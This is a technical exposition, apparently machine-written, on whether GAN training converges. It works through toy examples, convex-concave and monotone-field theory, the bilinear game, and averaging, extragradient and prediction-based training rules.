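# Local and global convergence of GAN training: the convex-concave and optimal-discriminator assumptions, and where they fail

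## GAN training as a game, and what it means for it to converge

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a method for producing new samples that resemble its training data, such as pictures of faces after training on photographs. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced it in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ scores samples, high for real data and low for generated ones. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate the two better, and the generator so that its samples score higher. GANs were among the leading ways to generate images for some years. Today's large image models mostly use diffusion. The survey *Image Modeling* (2026) explains that diffusion builds up an image in many steps, while a GAN needs one.

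An ordinary network trains on one loss function, and gradient descent reaches a local minimum under broad conditions. In a GAN, whatever lowers the generator's loss raises the discriminator's. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Differentiable Game Mechanics* that the convergence guarantee then fails. Training may converge, but it may also cycle indefinitely or diverge.

### The objective

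Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, write the common versions of the game in one formula:

$$V(G, D) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, f(D(x)) + \mathbb{E}_{z}\, f(-D(G(z))).$$

The first average is over the data and the second is over the noise. The discriminator maximises $V$ and the generator minimises it. The function $f$ is increasing and concave, so $V$ is large when the discriminator scores real samples high and generated ones low.

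Two choices of $f$ matter most. The logistic loss is $f(t) = -\log(1 + e^{-t})$, with $f'(0) = 1/2$ and $f''(0) = -1/4$. With it, $1/(1+e^{-D(x)})$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to $x$ being real, and $V$ is the objective of the 2014 paper. The Wasserstein loss is $f(t) = t$, which makes $V$ the average score of the data minus the average score of the generated samples. Martin Arjovsky, Soumith Chintala and Léon Bottou proposed it in 2017, together with a cap on how steep the discriminator may be. (Readers who go to Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, will find high scores on the generated samples instead. Replacing $D$ by $-D$ turns one convention into the other.)

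### A GAN with two parameters

The formula is easier to follow on a GAN small enough to solve by hand. Nagarajan and Kolter use one in which the data and the noise are both uniform on $[-1, 1]$, the generator is $G(z) = az$ and the discriminator is $D(x) = wx^2$. The generator can only stretch or shrink the noise. A positive $w$ gives high scores to values far from zero, and a negative $w$ gives them low ones. In this scaling example the objective is

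$$V(a, w) = \mathbb{E}\, f(wx^2) + \mathbb{E}\, f(-wa^2z^2),$$

and since $x^2$ and $z^2$ both average $1/3$, the Wasserstein loss reduces it to

$$V(a, w) = \tfrac{1}{3}\, w\,(1 - a^2).$$

A generator with $a = 0.5$ produces samples with too little spread. The discriminator can then raise $V$ by increasing $w$, and once $w$ is positive, the generator can lower $V$ by increasing $a$.

### The training rules

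In simultaneous gradient training, both players compute their gradients at the current point and move together, with some step size $h$:

$$\theta_D \leftarrow \theta_D + h\,\nabla_{\theta_D} V, \qquad \theta_G \leftarrow \theta_G - h\,\nabla_{\theta_G} V.$$

In alternating training, one player moves first and the other responds to the updated parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues' algorithm takes $k$ discriminator steps and then one generator step, with $k = 1$ in their experiments. In the scaling example with the Wasserstein loss, starting from $a = 0.5$, $w = 0$ with $h = 0.1$, the first step moves $w$ to 0.025 under both simultaneous and alternating training. Under simultaneous training, $a$ stays at 0.5 because its gradient is zero when $w = 0$. Under alternating training, the generator responds to the new $w$, so $a$ moves to about 0.5008. The difference is tiny here, but it can change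 the long-run behaviour.

Much of the theory studies simultaneous training in the limit of infinitely small steps. The parameters then follow an arrow attached to each point of parameter space, the vector field

$$v(\theta_G, \theta_D) = \left(-\nabla_{\theta_G} V,\ \nabla_{\theta_D} V\right).$$

For the scaling example with the Wasserstein loss this gives

$$\dot a = \tfrac{2}{3}\,aw, \qquad \dot w = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(1 - a^2),$$

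where the dot stands for the rate of change over training time.

If $v$ were steepest descent on a single function, the rate at which $\dot a$ changes with $w$ would equal the rate at which $\dot w$ changes with $a$. In the scaling example, the first rate is $2a/3$ and the second is $-2a/3$, so no such function exists. The signs differ because one player ascends the same $V$ that the other descends, and so the two rates can be equal only where the players' choices do not interact. Steepest descent on a single function can never return to a point it has left, because the function's value has fallen since then. Without such a function, the parameters can move in a loop.

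### Equilibria

A stationary point is a pair of parameter settings at which both gradients vanish, so that training started there stays there. A Nash equilibrium is a pair at which neither player can gain by changing only its own parameters; in a local Nash equilibrium this holds for small changes. A Nash equilibrium is stationary whenever the parameters are free to move in all directions. The converse fails, because a gradient also vanishes at the top of a hill, and a generator parked at a maximum of $V$ in its own parameters is at the worst point in its neighbourhood. Existence is a separate problem: for neural networks, as Letcher and colleagues note, nothing guarantees that a Nash equilibrium exists at all. (Nagarajan and Kolter use "equilibrium" in the sense of dynamical systems, for any point where the update is zero.)

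The scaling example has exactly two stationary points. The generator's gradient is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial a} = -2aw\;\mathbb{E}\left[z^2 f'(-wa^2z^2)\right],$$

and the expectation is positive for both losses, so the gradient vanishes only if $a = 0$ or $w = 0$. With $a = 0$, the discriminator's gradient is $\mathbb{E}[x^2 f'(wx^2)]$, which is always positive, so no stationary point has $a = 0$. With $w = 0$, the discriminator's gradient is $f'(0)(1 - a^2)/3$, which vanishes at $a = 1$ and $a = -1$.

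Both points are Nash equilibria. At $w = 0$ the objective equals $2f(0)$ for every $a$, so the generator cannot improve its outcome by changing $a$. At $a = \pm 1$ the objective equals $\mathbb{E}[f(wx^2) + f(-wx^2)]$, which never exceeds $2f(0)$ because $f$ is concave, so the discriminator cannot improve its outcome by changing $w$. Since $z$ and $-z$ have the same distribution, the generated samples are uniform on $[-1, 1]$ at both equilibria, like the data.

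### Local and global convergence

The standard definitions come from the theory of differential equations. An equilibrium is stable if, for any distance $\varepsilon > 0$, training that starts close enough to it stays within $\varepsilon$ of it. Stable training can therefore orbit the equilibrium forever without converging to it. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if, in addition, all training that starts close enough tends to it, and exponentially stable if the distance to it also shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t}$ for some $\lambda > 0$. Local convergence means asymptotic stability. In a neural network, many parameter settings give the same outputs, so equilibria often come in continuous families. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore count training as locally convergent if it tends to any equilibrium near the one under study.

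Global convergence means that training reaches an equilibrium from every allowed start. In the scaling example, the allowed starts must exclude the line $a = 0$. On that line the generator outputs zero for every noise value, and because $\dot a = 0$ it never changes, while $w$ grows without limit. Training also cannot reach the same equilibrium from every remaining start. In the limit of small steps, a run that starts with positive $a$ keeps $a$ positive and cannot reach the equilibrium at $a = -1$. The most that one could prove here is that every start with $a \neq 0$ leads to one of the two equilibria.

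### Four things that papers call convergence

The definitions above concern the last iterate, meaning the parameters at the end of training. This is normally what a practitioner keeps and uses.

Some theorems concern the averaged iterate, the mean of the parameters over all steps. According to *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017), only the average is sure to form an equilibrium in convex-concave games, while the last iterate may keep moving. The same paper rejects averaging for neural networks because their game is not convex-concave. In the scaling example with the Wasserstein loss, Nagarajan and Kolter's plots show the parameters orbiting the equilibrium. Over one full orbit $w$ returns to its old value, so $\dot w$ averages zero and $a^2$ averages exactly 1. The logarithm of $a$ also returns to its old value, so $w$ averages exactly 0. Since $a$ varies while $a^2$ averages 1, $a$ itself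 must average less than 1. An orbit on which $a$ swings between about 0.65 and 1.4 has a mean of roughly 0.96, so the averaged generator is too narrow however long one waits. Averaging across the wall is worse, because the mean of the two perfect generators $a = 1$ and $a = -1$ is $a = 0$.

A third kind of statement concerns the value of the objective, which is weak evidence about the generator. In the scaling example, $V$ equals its equilibrium value $2f(0)$ whenever $w = 0$, even if $a = 0.01$. In larger networks, the losses can also fluctuate while the generator improves. *The Numerics of GANs* (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017) compares alternating training with its own stabilised method for a GAN on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The losses fluctuated heavily under alternating training and stayed almost constant under the stabilised method. Yet the inception score,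 an automatic measure of image quality, improved at a comparable rate in both, with a slightly better final result for the stabilised method.

The fourth kind of convergence concerns the generated distribution, which is what users care about. It can hold while the parameters drift among settings that give the same samples. Matching the right distribution at one step is not enough, though, because training may not stay there. In the scaling example, the generator produces exactly the right distribution at $a = 1$, $w = 0.5$, and its next step moves away from it. The original convergence proof is of this fourth kind. Goodfellow and colleagues treat training as updating the distribution directly, and they remark that real training updates network parameters instead.

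### What failure looks like in practice

Oscillation is the most direct failure to converge, as in the scaling example with the Wasserstein loss. While the samples are too narrow, $w$ rises and pushes $a$ up. When $a$ reaches 1, $w$ is at its largest, so $a$ overshoots. The samples are now too wide, so $w$ falls and, once negative, pulls $a$ back below 1. In 2017, Mescheder and colleagues saw something similar when they trained small neural networks on eight narrow Gaussian clusters arranged in a circle. After 20,000 steps of simultaneous training, the generator was still jumping between clusters.

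Vanishing gradients stall training far from any equilibrium. With the logistic loss, the generator's gradient through a sample is scaled by a factor equal to the probability the discriminator assigns to that sample being real. Early in training the samples are poor, and a score of $-10$ makes this factor about 0.00005. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator minimise $-\mathbb{E}\, f(D(G(z)))$ instead, which replaces the factor with one minus that probability. Both factors are $1/2$ when the score is zero, and Nagarajan and Kolter find that the replacement does not change the linearised dynamics at equilibrium, so their local results cover both versions. With the Wasserstein loss, the factor is always 1.

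In mode collapse, the generator covers only a few of the data distribution's modes, the regions where it concentrates. For example, it might produce only a handful of faces after training on thousands. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator's best response is to map every noise value to whichever sample has the highest score, and no term in $V$ directly rewards variety. Only further discriminator updates can lower the score of the overproduced sample. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that training the generator too long without updating the discriminator could cause this collapse, which they called "the Helvetica scenario". Collapse need not show up as instability, since a generator can in principle stop changing while its samples still leave out half the data.

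### Convexity, and the question it raises

Proofs that training converges from any starting point have mostly relied on the shape of $V$. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl, and concave if the line never passes above it, as with a dome. An objective is convex-concave if it is convex in the minimising player's parameters and concave in the maximising player's parameters, in each case for every fixed choice of the other player's parameters. In the scaling example, the discriminator's half of this condition holds because $f$ is concave and $D$ is linear in $w$, but it is less obvious whether the generator's half holds.

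For neural networks the condition fails on both sides, and Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that the classical conditions for global convergence do not apply to them. Luo, Chen and Zhu (2026), in *Controlled-Minimax*, report that local convergence can be proved under strict assumptions, but that global convergence is often neither guaranteed nor understood. Network size and complexity cannot explain such difficulties in a GAN with one or two parameters, so these GANs are a good place to ask which assumptions let one prove convergence from any starting point, and whether even GANs this small satisfy them.

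## What convex-concave objectives guarantee

Proofs of global convergence have assumed convexity either in the generator's distribution of samples or in its parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues optimize the distribution directly and use convexity in that distribution. Later papers assume convexity in the parameters, which are what training adjusts. A GAN's objective can be convex in the distribution but not in the parameters, so a proof for distributions does not establish convergence for ordinary training.

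### Convexity in the generated distribution

Let $p_{\text{data}}$ be the density of the data and $p_g$ the density of the generated samples. The objective is then

$$V(p_g, D) = \int \left[\,p_{\text{data}}(x)\, f(D(x)) + p_g(x)\, f(-D(x))\,\right] dx.$$

For a fixed discriminator, $V$ is linear in $p_g$, and therefore convex. Linearity here means that an equal mixture of two generated distributions gives the average of their values of $V$. For a fixed $p_g$, $V$ is concave in the function $D$ because $f$ is concave. So every GAN of this form is convex-concave if the players can choose any distribution and any discriminator.

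Goodfellow and colleagues build on this in Proposition 2, for the logistic loss. They assume that both networks have enough capacity, that the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator step, and that each generator step changes $p_g$ itself to improve the objective. Since the objective is convex in $p_g$, they conclude that $p_g$ converges to $p_{\text{data}}$.

"Enough capacity" means unlimited capacity here. The generator can produce any density, and the discriminator can be any function, so one can find the best discriminator separately at each $x$. If $y$ is the probability it assigns to $x$ being real, it maximises $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log y + p_g(x)\log(1-y)$, and the answer is

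$$y = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}.$$

A value of $x$ that is three times as likely under the data as under the generator gets $y = 0.75$.

Substituting the optimal discriminator into $V$ turns the game into a minimisation over $p_g$ alone. $V$ then equals $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$. This divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are, and it is zero only when they are equal. The function being minimised is a maximum of linear functions of $p_g$, one for each discriminator, so it is convex. Its gradient equals the gradient of $V$ with the optimal discriminator held fixed. A generator step computed with the discriminator held fixed is therefore a descent step on the divergence, but only if the discriminator is optimal at that step.

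The updates must be small, and the proposition is slightly imprecise about this. It only requires each step to improve the objective, but such steps could shrink so fast that $p_g$ stops short of $p_{\text{data}}$. The proof relies on the stronger condition that the updates follow gradient descent on a convex function with a single minimum.

Updating the distribution itself is the premise furthest from practice. Take the scaling example at $a = 0.5$, where the samples are uniform on $[-0.5, 0.5]$. A small step towards the data in distribution space could mix in 10% of the data distribution, which would place 5% of the samples outside that interval and leave the rest inside. No value of $a$ generates such a mixture, because the generator can only stretch all of its samples at once. Their remark that real training updates parameters instead comes right after the proof. Goodfellow and colleagues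 add there that a real generator covers a limited family of distributions, and that a multilayer network introduces multiple critical points in parameter space. They still regard such networks as a reasonable choice, on the strength of their performance in practice and despite the missing guarantee. They also write that training the discriminator to its optimum before each generator step would cost too much computation and would overfit on a finite dataset. (What an optimal discriminator does for a generator with parameters is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

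One can drop the optimal discriminator and keep the rest. Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues (2017), in *On Convergence and Stability of GANs*, do so with the notion of regret, which is how much worse a player has done over $T$ rounds than with the best single choice in hindsight. Suppose the players choose from closed, bounded, convex sets and the objective is convex-concave. If their regrets are $R_1$ and $R_2$, and bars denote averages over the rounds, then

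$$\max_{D} V(\bar p_g, D) - \min_{p_g} V(p_g, \bar D) \le \frac{R_1 + R_2}{T}.$$

The left side measures how much the players could still gain by deviating from the averages. With suitable step sizes, gradient steps keep the regret growing more slowly than $T$, so this gain tends to zero even though neither player ever plays optimally. The result applies only to the averages. In distribution space this is a minor limitation, because $\bar p_g$ is a mixture of all the distributions generated so far, and one can sample from it by picking a saved generator at random and drawing a sample from it. Averaging the parameters of those generators does not, in general, produce this mixture.

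### Convexity in the parameters

Write $\theta$ for the generator's parameters, $\psi$ for the discriminator's, and $\omega$ for both together. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, bring to GANs a body of theory that treats minimisation and games alike. It works with the training field of the previous section with its sign reversed,

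$$F(\omega) = \left(\nabla_\theta V,\ -\nabla_\psi V\right),$$

so that a simultaneous step is $\omega \leftarrow \omega - hF(\omega)$. As Shen and Kılınç-Karzan (2026), in *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities*, define it, $F$ is monotone if

$$\left(F(\omega) - F(\omega')\right)\cdot(\omega - \omega') \ge 0 \quad \text{for all allowed } \omega, \omega'.$$

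In the limit of small steps, this means that two training runs never move further apart. If one of them sits at an equilibrium, the other never moves further from it, but the definition doesn't guarantee that it gets closer.

A convex-concave objective always gives a monotone field. Take two points $(\theta, \psi)$ and $(\theta', \psi')$. A convex function lies above its tangents, so convexity in $\theta$, used once with $\psi$ fixed and once with $\psi'$ fixed, gives

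$$V(\theta',\psi) + V(\theta,\psi') \ge V(\theta,\psi) + V(\theta',\psi') - \left(\nabla_\theta V(\omega) - \nabla_\theta V(\omega')\right)\cdot(\theta - \theta').$$

Concavity in $\psi$ gives the same inequality with $\le$ in place of $\ge$ and $\psi$ in place of $\theta$ in the last term. Subtracting one inequality from the other cancels the values of $V$ and leaves the inequality that defines monotonicity.

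Gemp and Mahadevan (2018), in *Global Convergence to the Equilibrium of GANs using Variational Inequalities*, use a test based on the matrix $J$ of derivatives of $F$. The field is monotone if $J + J^\top$ has no negative eigenvalue at any point. In a game where both players share one objective,

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} V_{\theta\theta} & V_{\theta\psi} \\ -V_{\psi\theta} & -V_{\psi\psi} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J + J^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2V_{\theta\theta} & 0 \\ 0 & -2V_{\psi\psi} \end{pmatrix},$$

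where the subscripts stand for second derivatives. The terms that couple the players cancel. Monotonicity therefore depends only on each player's own curvature, while the coupling that makes parameters rotate can be as strong as one likes. (If the generator minimises the alternative loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommend, the players no longer share an objective and the coupling terms need not cancel. Gidel and colleagues note that convexity of each player's loss is then necessary for monotonicity but no longer sufficient.)

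### When plain gradient steps converge

Let $\omega^*$ be an equilibrium where $F(\omega^*) = 0$. Expanding the square of the distance after one simultaneous step gives

$$\|\omega_{t+1} - \omega^*\|^2 = \|\omega_t - \omega^*\|^2 - 2h\,F(\omega_t)\cdot(\omega_t - \omega^*) + h^2\|F(\omega_t)\|^2.$$

The last term always increases the distance, while the middle term never does if $F$ is monotone. Training converges only if the middle term decreases the distance by more than the last term increases it, and a convex-concave objective does not ensure this.

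Strong monotonicity does ensure that the last iterate converges, if the step size is small enough and $F$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two points. It requires the product in the definition to be at least $\mu\|\omega - \omega'\|^2$ for some $\mu > 0$, which holds when $V$ curves upwards in $\theta$ and downwards in $\psi$ by at least $\mu$ in every direction. Each step of simultaneous training then multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by at most $1 - 2h\mu + h^2L^2$. This factor is less than 1 for step sizes $h < 2\mu/L^2$, so training converges from any start.

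Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, prove a local theorem of this kind. They assume a stationary point with a neighbourhood in which the second derivatives satisfy

$$V_{\theta\theta} \succeq \delta I, \qquad V_{\psi\psi} \preceq -\delta I, \qquad \delta > 0,$$

meaning that the curvature is at least $\delta$ in each player's favour. They follow the function $\tfrac12\|\nabla V\|^2$, and they let $K$ bound how fast its gradient can change. With the step size $h = \delta/K$, every simultaneous step in the neighbourhood multiplies the squared gradient norm by at most $1 - \delta^2/(2K)$. The coupling terms cancel in their proof just as they do in $J + J^\top$, so that only the curvature remains.

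Nie and Patel (2018), in *Towards a Better Understanding and Regularization of GAN Training Dynamics*, list this result among those on global convergence, but it is global only if the curvature condition holds everywhere. Nowozin and colleagues argue that their conditions, without the word "strong", are necessary for a saddle point to be a valid solution. However, the result depends on the strong version, because the guaranteed decrease vanishes at $\delta = 0$. The scaling example has $\delta = 0$ at its equilibria, because the objective does not depend on $a$ when $w = 0$.

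### The bilinear game

The simplest convex-concave objective without curvature is

$$V(\theta, \psi) = \theta\psi,$$

with one parameter for each player. It arises from a real, if tiny, GAN, which Gemp and Mahadevan study as part of a larger one. The data have mean $m$, the generator adds a shift $b$ to noise with mean zero, and the discriminator is $D(x) = wx$. With the Wasserstein loss $V = w(m - b)$, which is $\theta\psi$ with $\theta = m - b$ and $\psi = w$. For fixed $\psi$ the objective is a straight line in $\theta$, and for fixed $\theta$ it is a straight line in $\psi$. A straight line is both convex and concave, so the game is convex-concave on the whole plane. Its only equilibrium is $(0, 0)$.

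The field is $F = (\psi, -\theta)$, which is always perpendicular to the line from the equilibrium. In the limit of small steps the parameters circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. A finite step goes off along the tangent of the circle and so lands outside it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - h\psi_t, \qquad \psi_{t+1} = \psi_t + h\theta_t,$$

$$\theta_{t+1}^2 + \psi_{t+1}^2 = (1 + h^2)\left(\theta_t^2 + \psi_t^2\right).$$

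Each simultaneous step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1 + h^2}$. With $h = 0.1$ this factor is only about 1.005, but after 1,000 steps the distance has grown about 145-fold. If the generated mean starts one unit from the data mean, it ends up oscillating around it with an amplitude of about 145 units.

Alternating training does better but still doesn't converge. If the generator updates first and the discriminator responds, $\theta^2 - h\theta\psi + \psi^2$ stays constant. The parameters therefore stay on an ellipse, and with $h = 0.1$ their distance from the equilibrium varies by about 5%.

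Other nonnegative step sizes do not help either. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, consider time-varying step sizes $\alpha_t$ for the generator and $\beta_t$ for the discriminator. Each step then multiplies areas in the plane by $1 + \alpha_t\beta_t$. Convergence to the equilibrium from every starting point would require areas to shrink to zero, but they cannot shrink when $\alpha_t, \beta_t \ge 0$. They prove the same failure for bilinear games in any number of dimensions, provided there is some coupling between the players.

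A convex-concave objective therefore does not guarantee that the last iterate of plain gradient training converges, even with exact gradients and a unique equilibrium, though a little curvature would be enough. Adding $\tfrac{\delta}{2}(\theta^2 - \psi^2)$ to $\theta\psi$ makes simultaneous training converge whenever $h < 2\delta/(1 + \delta^2)$, so at $h = 0.1$ a $\delta$ slightly above 0.05 is enough.

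### What averaging achieves

Many of the guarantees for convex-concave objectives concern the averaged iterate, and the reason is visible in a short calculation. Suppose the allowed parameters form a bounded convex set in which no two points are more than $R$ apart, and that $\|F\|$ is at most $M$ there. After each step, one moves any parameters that have left the set back to its nearest point, which never takes them further from an allowed point. Replace $\omega^*$ in the distance formula by an arbitrary allowed point $\omega'$ and add the formula up over $T$ steps. The distances cancel except for the first and last, which leaves

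$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t F(\omega_t)\cdot(\omega_t - \omega') \le \frac{R^2}{2hT} + \frac{hM^2}{2}.$$

Convexity now enters twice. It shows that each term on the left is at least $V(\theta_t, \psi') - V(\theta', \psi_t)$, and then that the average of these differences is at least $V(\bar\theta, \psi') - V(\theta', \bar\psi)$. The result is

$$\max_{\psi'} V(\bar\theta, \psi') - \min_{\theta'} V(\theta', \bar\psi) \le \frac{R^2}{2hT} + \frac{hM^2}{2}.$$

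This is the noiseless case of a theorem of Gidel and colleagues, which also covers gradients estimated from small random batches of data, as in real training. The bound then holds on average over the randomness, and the variance of the estimates adds to $M^2$. The left side of the bound is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

With a fixed $h$, the second term on the right does not vanish as $T$ grows. If the number of steps is known in advance, we can choose $h$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. We can also let the steps shrink like $1/\sqrt{t}$, which adds a logarithmic factor to the bound. In the bilinear game with both parameters confined to $[-1, 1]$, the best fixed step size gives a bound of $4/\sqrt{T}$, so after 10,000 steps the averages satisfy $|\bar\theta| + |\bar\psi| \le 0.04$.

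The bounded set is essential, because averaging the iterates can fail without it. Gidel and colleagues show that averaging fails on the unrestricted bilinear game under simultaneous training with a constant step size, although Kodali and colleagues call it the simple solution to cycling in convex-concave toy games. Up to a sign, each coordinate of the average equals the net change in the other parameter divided by $hT$, where $h$ is the step size and $T$ is the number of steps, and this change grows exponentially. With $h = 0.1$, the average after 1,000 steps is about 1.4 times as far from the equilibrium as the starting point was. Under alternating training the change stays bounded, so the average after 1,000 steps is at most about 2% as far from the equilibrium as the starting point was.

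Shrinking the step sizes makes the average converge in the simultaneous case too. The standard conditions are that the step sizes have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum, as with $h_t = 1/t$. With this choice, the parameters keep circling the equilibrium, and their distance from it grows to about 1.92 times its starting value before leveling off. The average of the iterates, weighted by step size, tends to zero, but only as fast as $1/\log T$.

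Yadav, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilizing Adversarial Nets With Prediction Methods*, prove a similar theorem for a modified training rule. They assume a convex-concave objective, gradients of bounded expected size, and a discriminator gradient that changes at a bounded rate as the generator moves. They also assume that the iterates stay within a fixed expected distance of the equilibrium, which is an assumption about the very training run under study. With step sizes proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$ at step $k$, the averaged iterates satisfy a bound of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ on the expected value of

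$$P(\theta, \psi) = V(\theta, \psi^*) - V(\theta^*, \psi).$$

$P$ evaluates each player against only the opponent's equilibrium parameters, whereas the measure of Gidel and colleagues lets the opponent respond in the worst way. As a result, $P$ is zero everywhere in the bilinear game, where $\theta^* = \psi^* = 0$, although Yadav and colleagues write that it is positive away from a saddle point. The theorem therefore holds for any parameters in that game and gives no information about convergence.

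### Changing the training rule

The last iterate can converge on every smooth convex-concave objective if one changes the rule. The extragradient method, which Korpelevich introduced in 1976, takes a trial step, computes the gradients at the trial point, and then applies them from the original point:

$$\omega_{t+1/2} = \omega_t - hF(\omega_t), \qquad \omega_{t+1} = \omega_t - hF(\omega_{t+1/2}).$$

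In the bilinear game the trial point lies further round the circle, and the field there points slightly inwards as seen from the original point. Substituting the trial step gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - h^2)\,\theta_t - h\psi_t, \qquad \psi_{t+1} = (1 - h^2)\,\psi_t + h\theta_t.$$

The squared distance changes by the factor $(1 - h^2)^2 + h^2 = 1 - h^2 + h^4$, which is below 1 for every $h$ between 0 and 1. At $h = 0.1$, the distance falls to about 0.7% of its starting value in 1,000 steps, whereas simultaneous training increased it 145-fold in the same number of steps. Each step requires two gradient computations per player. Gidel and colleagues avoid one of them by reusing the gradient from the previous trial point, and they prove that the last iterate of this version converges exponentially if $F$ is strongly monotone.

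Yadav and colleagues instead change alternating training. After the generator moves from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, the discriminator computes its gradient as if the generator had repeated that move and reached $\theta_{t+1} + (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t)$. In the bilinear game, this prediction turns the orbit into a damped oscillation. A calculation with the update matrix shows that each step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1 - h^2}$ on average, which again leaves about 0.7% of the initial distance after 1,000 steps at $h = 0.1$. Each step uses one gradient per player. This calculation is needed because the theorem about $P$ cannot support the method in the bilinear game.

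Plain gradient steps can also reach the equilibrium if some step sizes are negative. Shugart and Altschuler use pairs of steps. One step has size $h$ for the generator and $-h$ for the discriminator, and the other swaps the signs. The product of the two players' step sizes is now negative in each step, so both steps shrink areas. Their first-order effects cancel, and the pair multiplies both parameters by exactly $1 - h^2$. Shugart and Altschuler prove that the method converges in this game only if the step sizes vary over time, differ between the players and are sometimes negative. For general convex-concave objectives they use a randomised variant, and their guarantee applies to the best iterate seen during training, not the last one.

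The general theory is most complete for extragradient. Korpelevich proved that its last iterate converges whenever $F$ is monotone and changes at a rate bounded by $L$, if the step size is small enough. According to Shen and Kılınç-Karzan, later work proved an error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ in 2020 under an extra smoothness assumption, removed that assumption in 2022, and in 2024 obtained an error that falls strictly faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. Most of these methods need $L$ in advance to set the step size. Shen and Kılınç-Karzan give versions that adapt the step size as they run and keep the fastest of these rates, even for fields with no single bound $L$ on the whole domain.

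With exact gradients, a convex-concave objective guarantees global convergence of the last iterate for extragradient, but not for the usual training rule. For gradients from random batches, Gidel and colleagues' theorems for extragradient cover only the averaged iterate on a bounded set. With a constant step size, an error proportional to the variance of the gradients remains, but the theorems don't need the bound on the size of the gradients that plain averaging requires.

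### From the theorems to neural networks

The averaging argument uses convexity in two places, and both fail for neural networks. Gidel and colleagues state that GANs built from neural networks generally give non-monotone fields, so the quantity that gradient steps control no longer bounds what the players can gain. Even if every iterate were good, their average may not be, as with the two perfect generators in the scaling example. Shugart and Altschuler call averaged iterates in GAN training "nonsensical models".

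Averaging can still help in practice. Gidel and colleagues trained GANs on CIFAR-10 with five variants of the Adam optimiser and compared inception scores with and without a uniform average of the generator's parameters. With a larger generator and a penalty on the discriminator's gradients, averaging raised the mean score for all five, for example from 7.90 to 8.47 for their extragradient version of Adam. With a smaller architecture and a Wasserstein loss, the effect was mixed. The extragradient version stayed at 6.38, and simultaneous Adam fell from 6.05 to 5.85. A network is nearly linear over a small enough region of its parameters, so averaging iterates that lie close together may well give a sensible generator. The convex-concave theorems neither assume nor prove that training ends in such a region.

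The modified rules also have experimental support that their theorems do not explain. Yadav and colleagues trained a standard convolutional GAN on CIFAR-10, using five random seeds at each of five learning rates. Ordinary training collapsed in 20 of the 25 runs, and training with the prediction step collapsed in one. An epoch took 38 seconds with prediction and 35 without. The damping they derive for the bilinear game is a plausible reason for the difference in collapses, since it comes from the coupling between the players and does not need curvature. But the global theorem assumes a convex-concave objective, which Nie and Patel argue is unrealistic even for a very simple GAN.

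## Simple GANs whose objectives are not convex-concave

A convex-concave objective must be convex in the generator's parameters for every fixed discriminator. In a GAN with one or two parameters, one can check this by differentiating the objective twice. Take a single generator parameter $\theta$ and let $u = D(G_\theta(z))$ be the score of a generated sample. Then

$$V_{\theta\theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[f''(-u)\left(\frac{\partial u}{\partial\theta}\right)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f'(-u)\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial\theta^2}\right].$$

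The term with $f''$ is never positive, because $f$ is concave. This concavity helps make $V$ concave in the discriminator's parameters, but it works against convexity in $\theta$. $V$ can be convex in $\theta$ only if the term with $f'$ offsets the term with $f''$, and the sign of the $f'$ term depends on the curvature of the scores as functions of $\theta$.

### Linear generators and discriminators

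In Proposition 3.1, Nagarajan and Kolter state that $V$ can be concave in both players' parameters for a large part of the discriminator's parameter space, including regions arbitrarily close to equilibrium. Their example has one-dimensional data and noise, with $G(z) = az + b$ and $D(x) = wx + c$. The score of a generated sample is then linear in $a$ and $b$, so the term with $f'$ vanishes and

$$V_{aa} = w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[z^2 f''(-w(az+b)-c)\right], \qquad V_{bb} = w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f''(-w(az+b)-c)\right].$$

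With the logistic loss $f''$ is negative everywhere, so both derivatives are negative whenever $w \neq 0$. The generator is minimising a concave function.

Gradient steps on a convex function usually get shorter as they approach the minimum, but here they get longer as $b$ increases. With $w = 1$ and $a = c = 0$, the slope of $V$ in $b$ is $-0.5$ at $b = 0$ and about $-0.95$ at $b = 3$. The generator would keep increasing $b$ forever unless the discriminator changed.

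Nie and Patel study a similar GAN in $n$ dimensions. The data are Gaussian with mean $m$ and covariance $\sigma^2 I$, and the noise has the same covariance and mean zero. The generator only has to shift the noise, so $G(z) = z + b$, and the discriminator is $D(x) = w\cdot x$. The objective is

$$V(b, w) = \mathbb{E}\, f(w\cdot x) + \mathbb{E}\, f(-w\cdot(b+z)),$$

and its only equilibrium is $b = m$, $w = 0$. Differentiating twice gives

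$$V_{bb} = \mathbb{E}\left[f''(-w\cdot(b+z))\right] ww^\top,$$

$$V_{ww} = \mathbb{E}\left[f''(w\cdot x)\,xx^\top\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[f''(-w\cdot(b+z))\,(b+z)(b+z)^\top\right].$$

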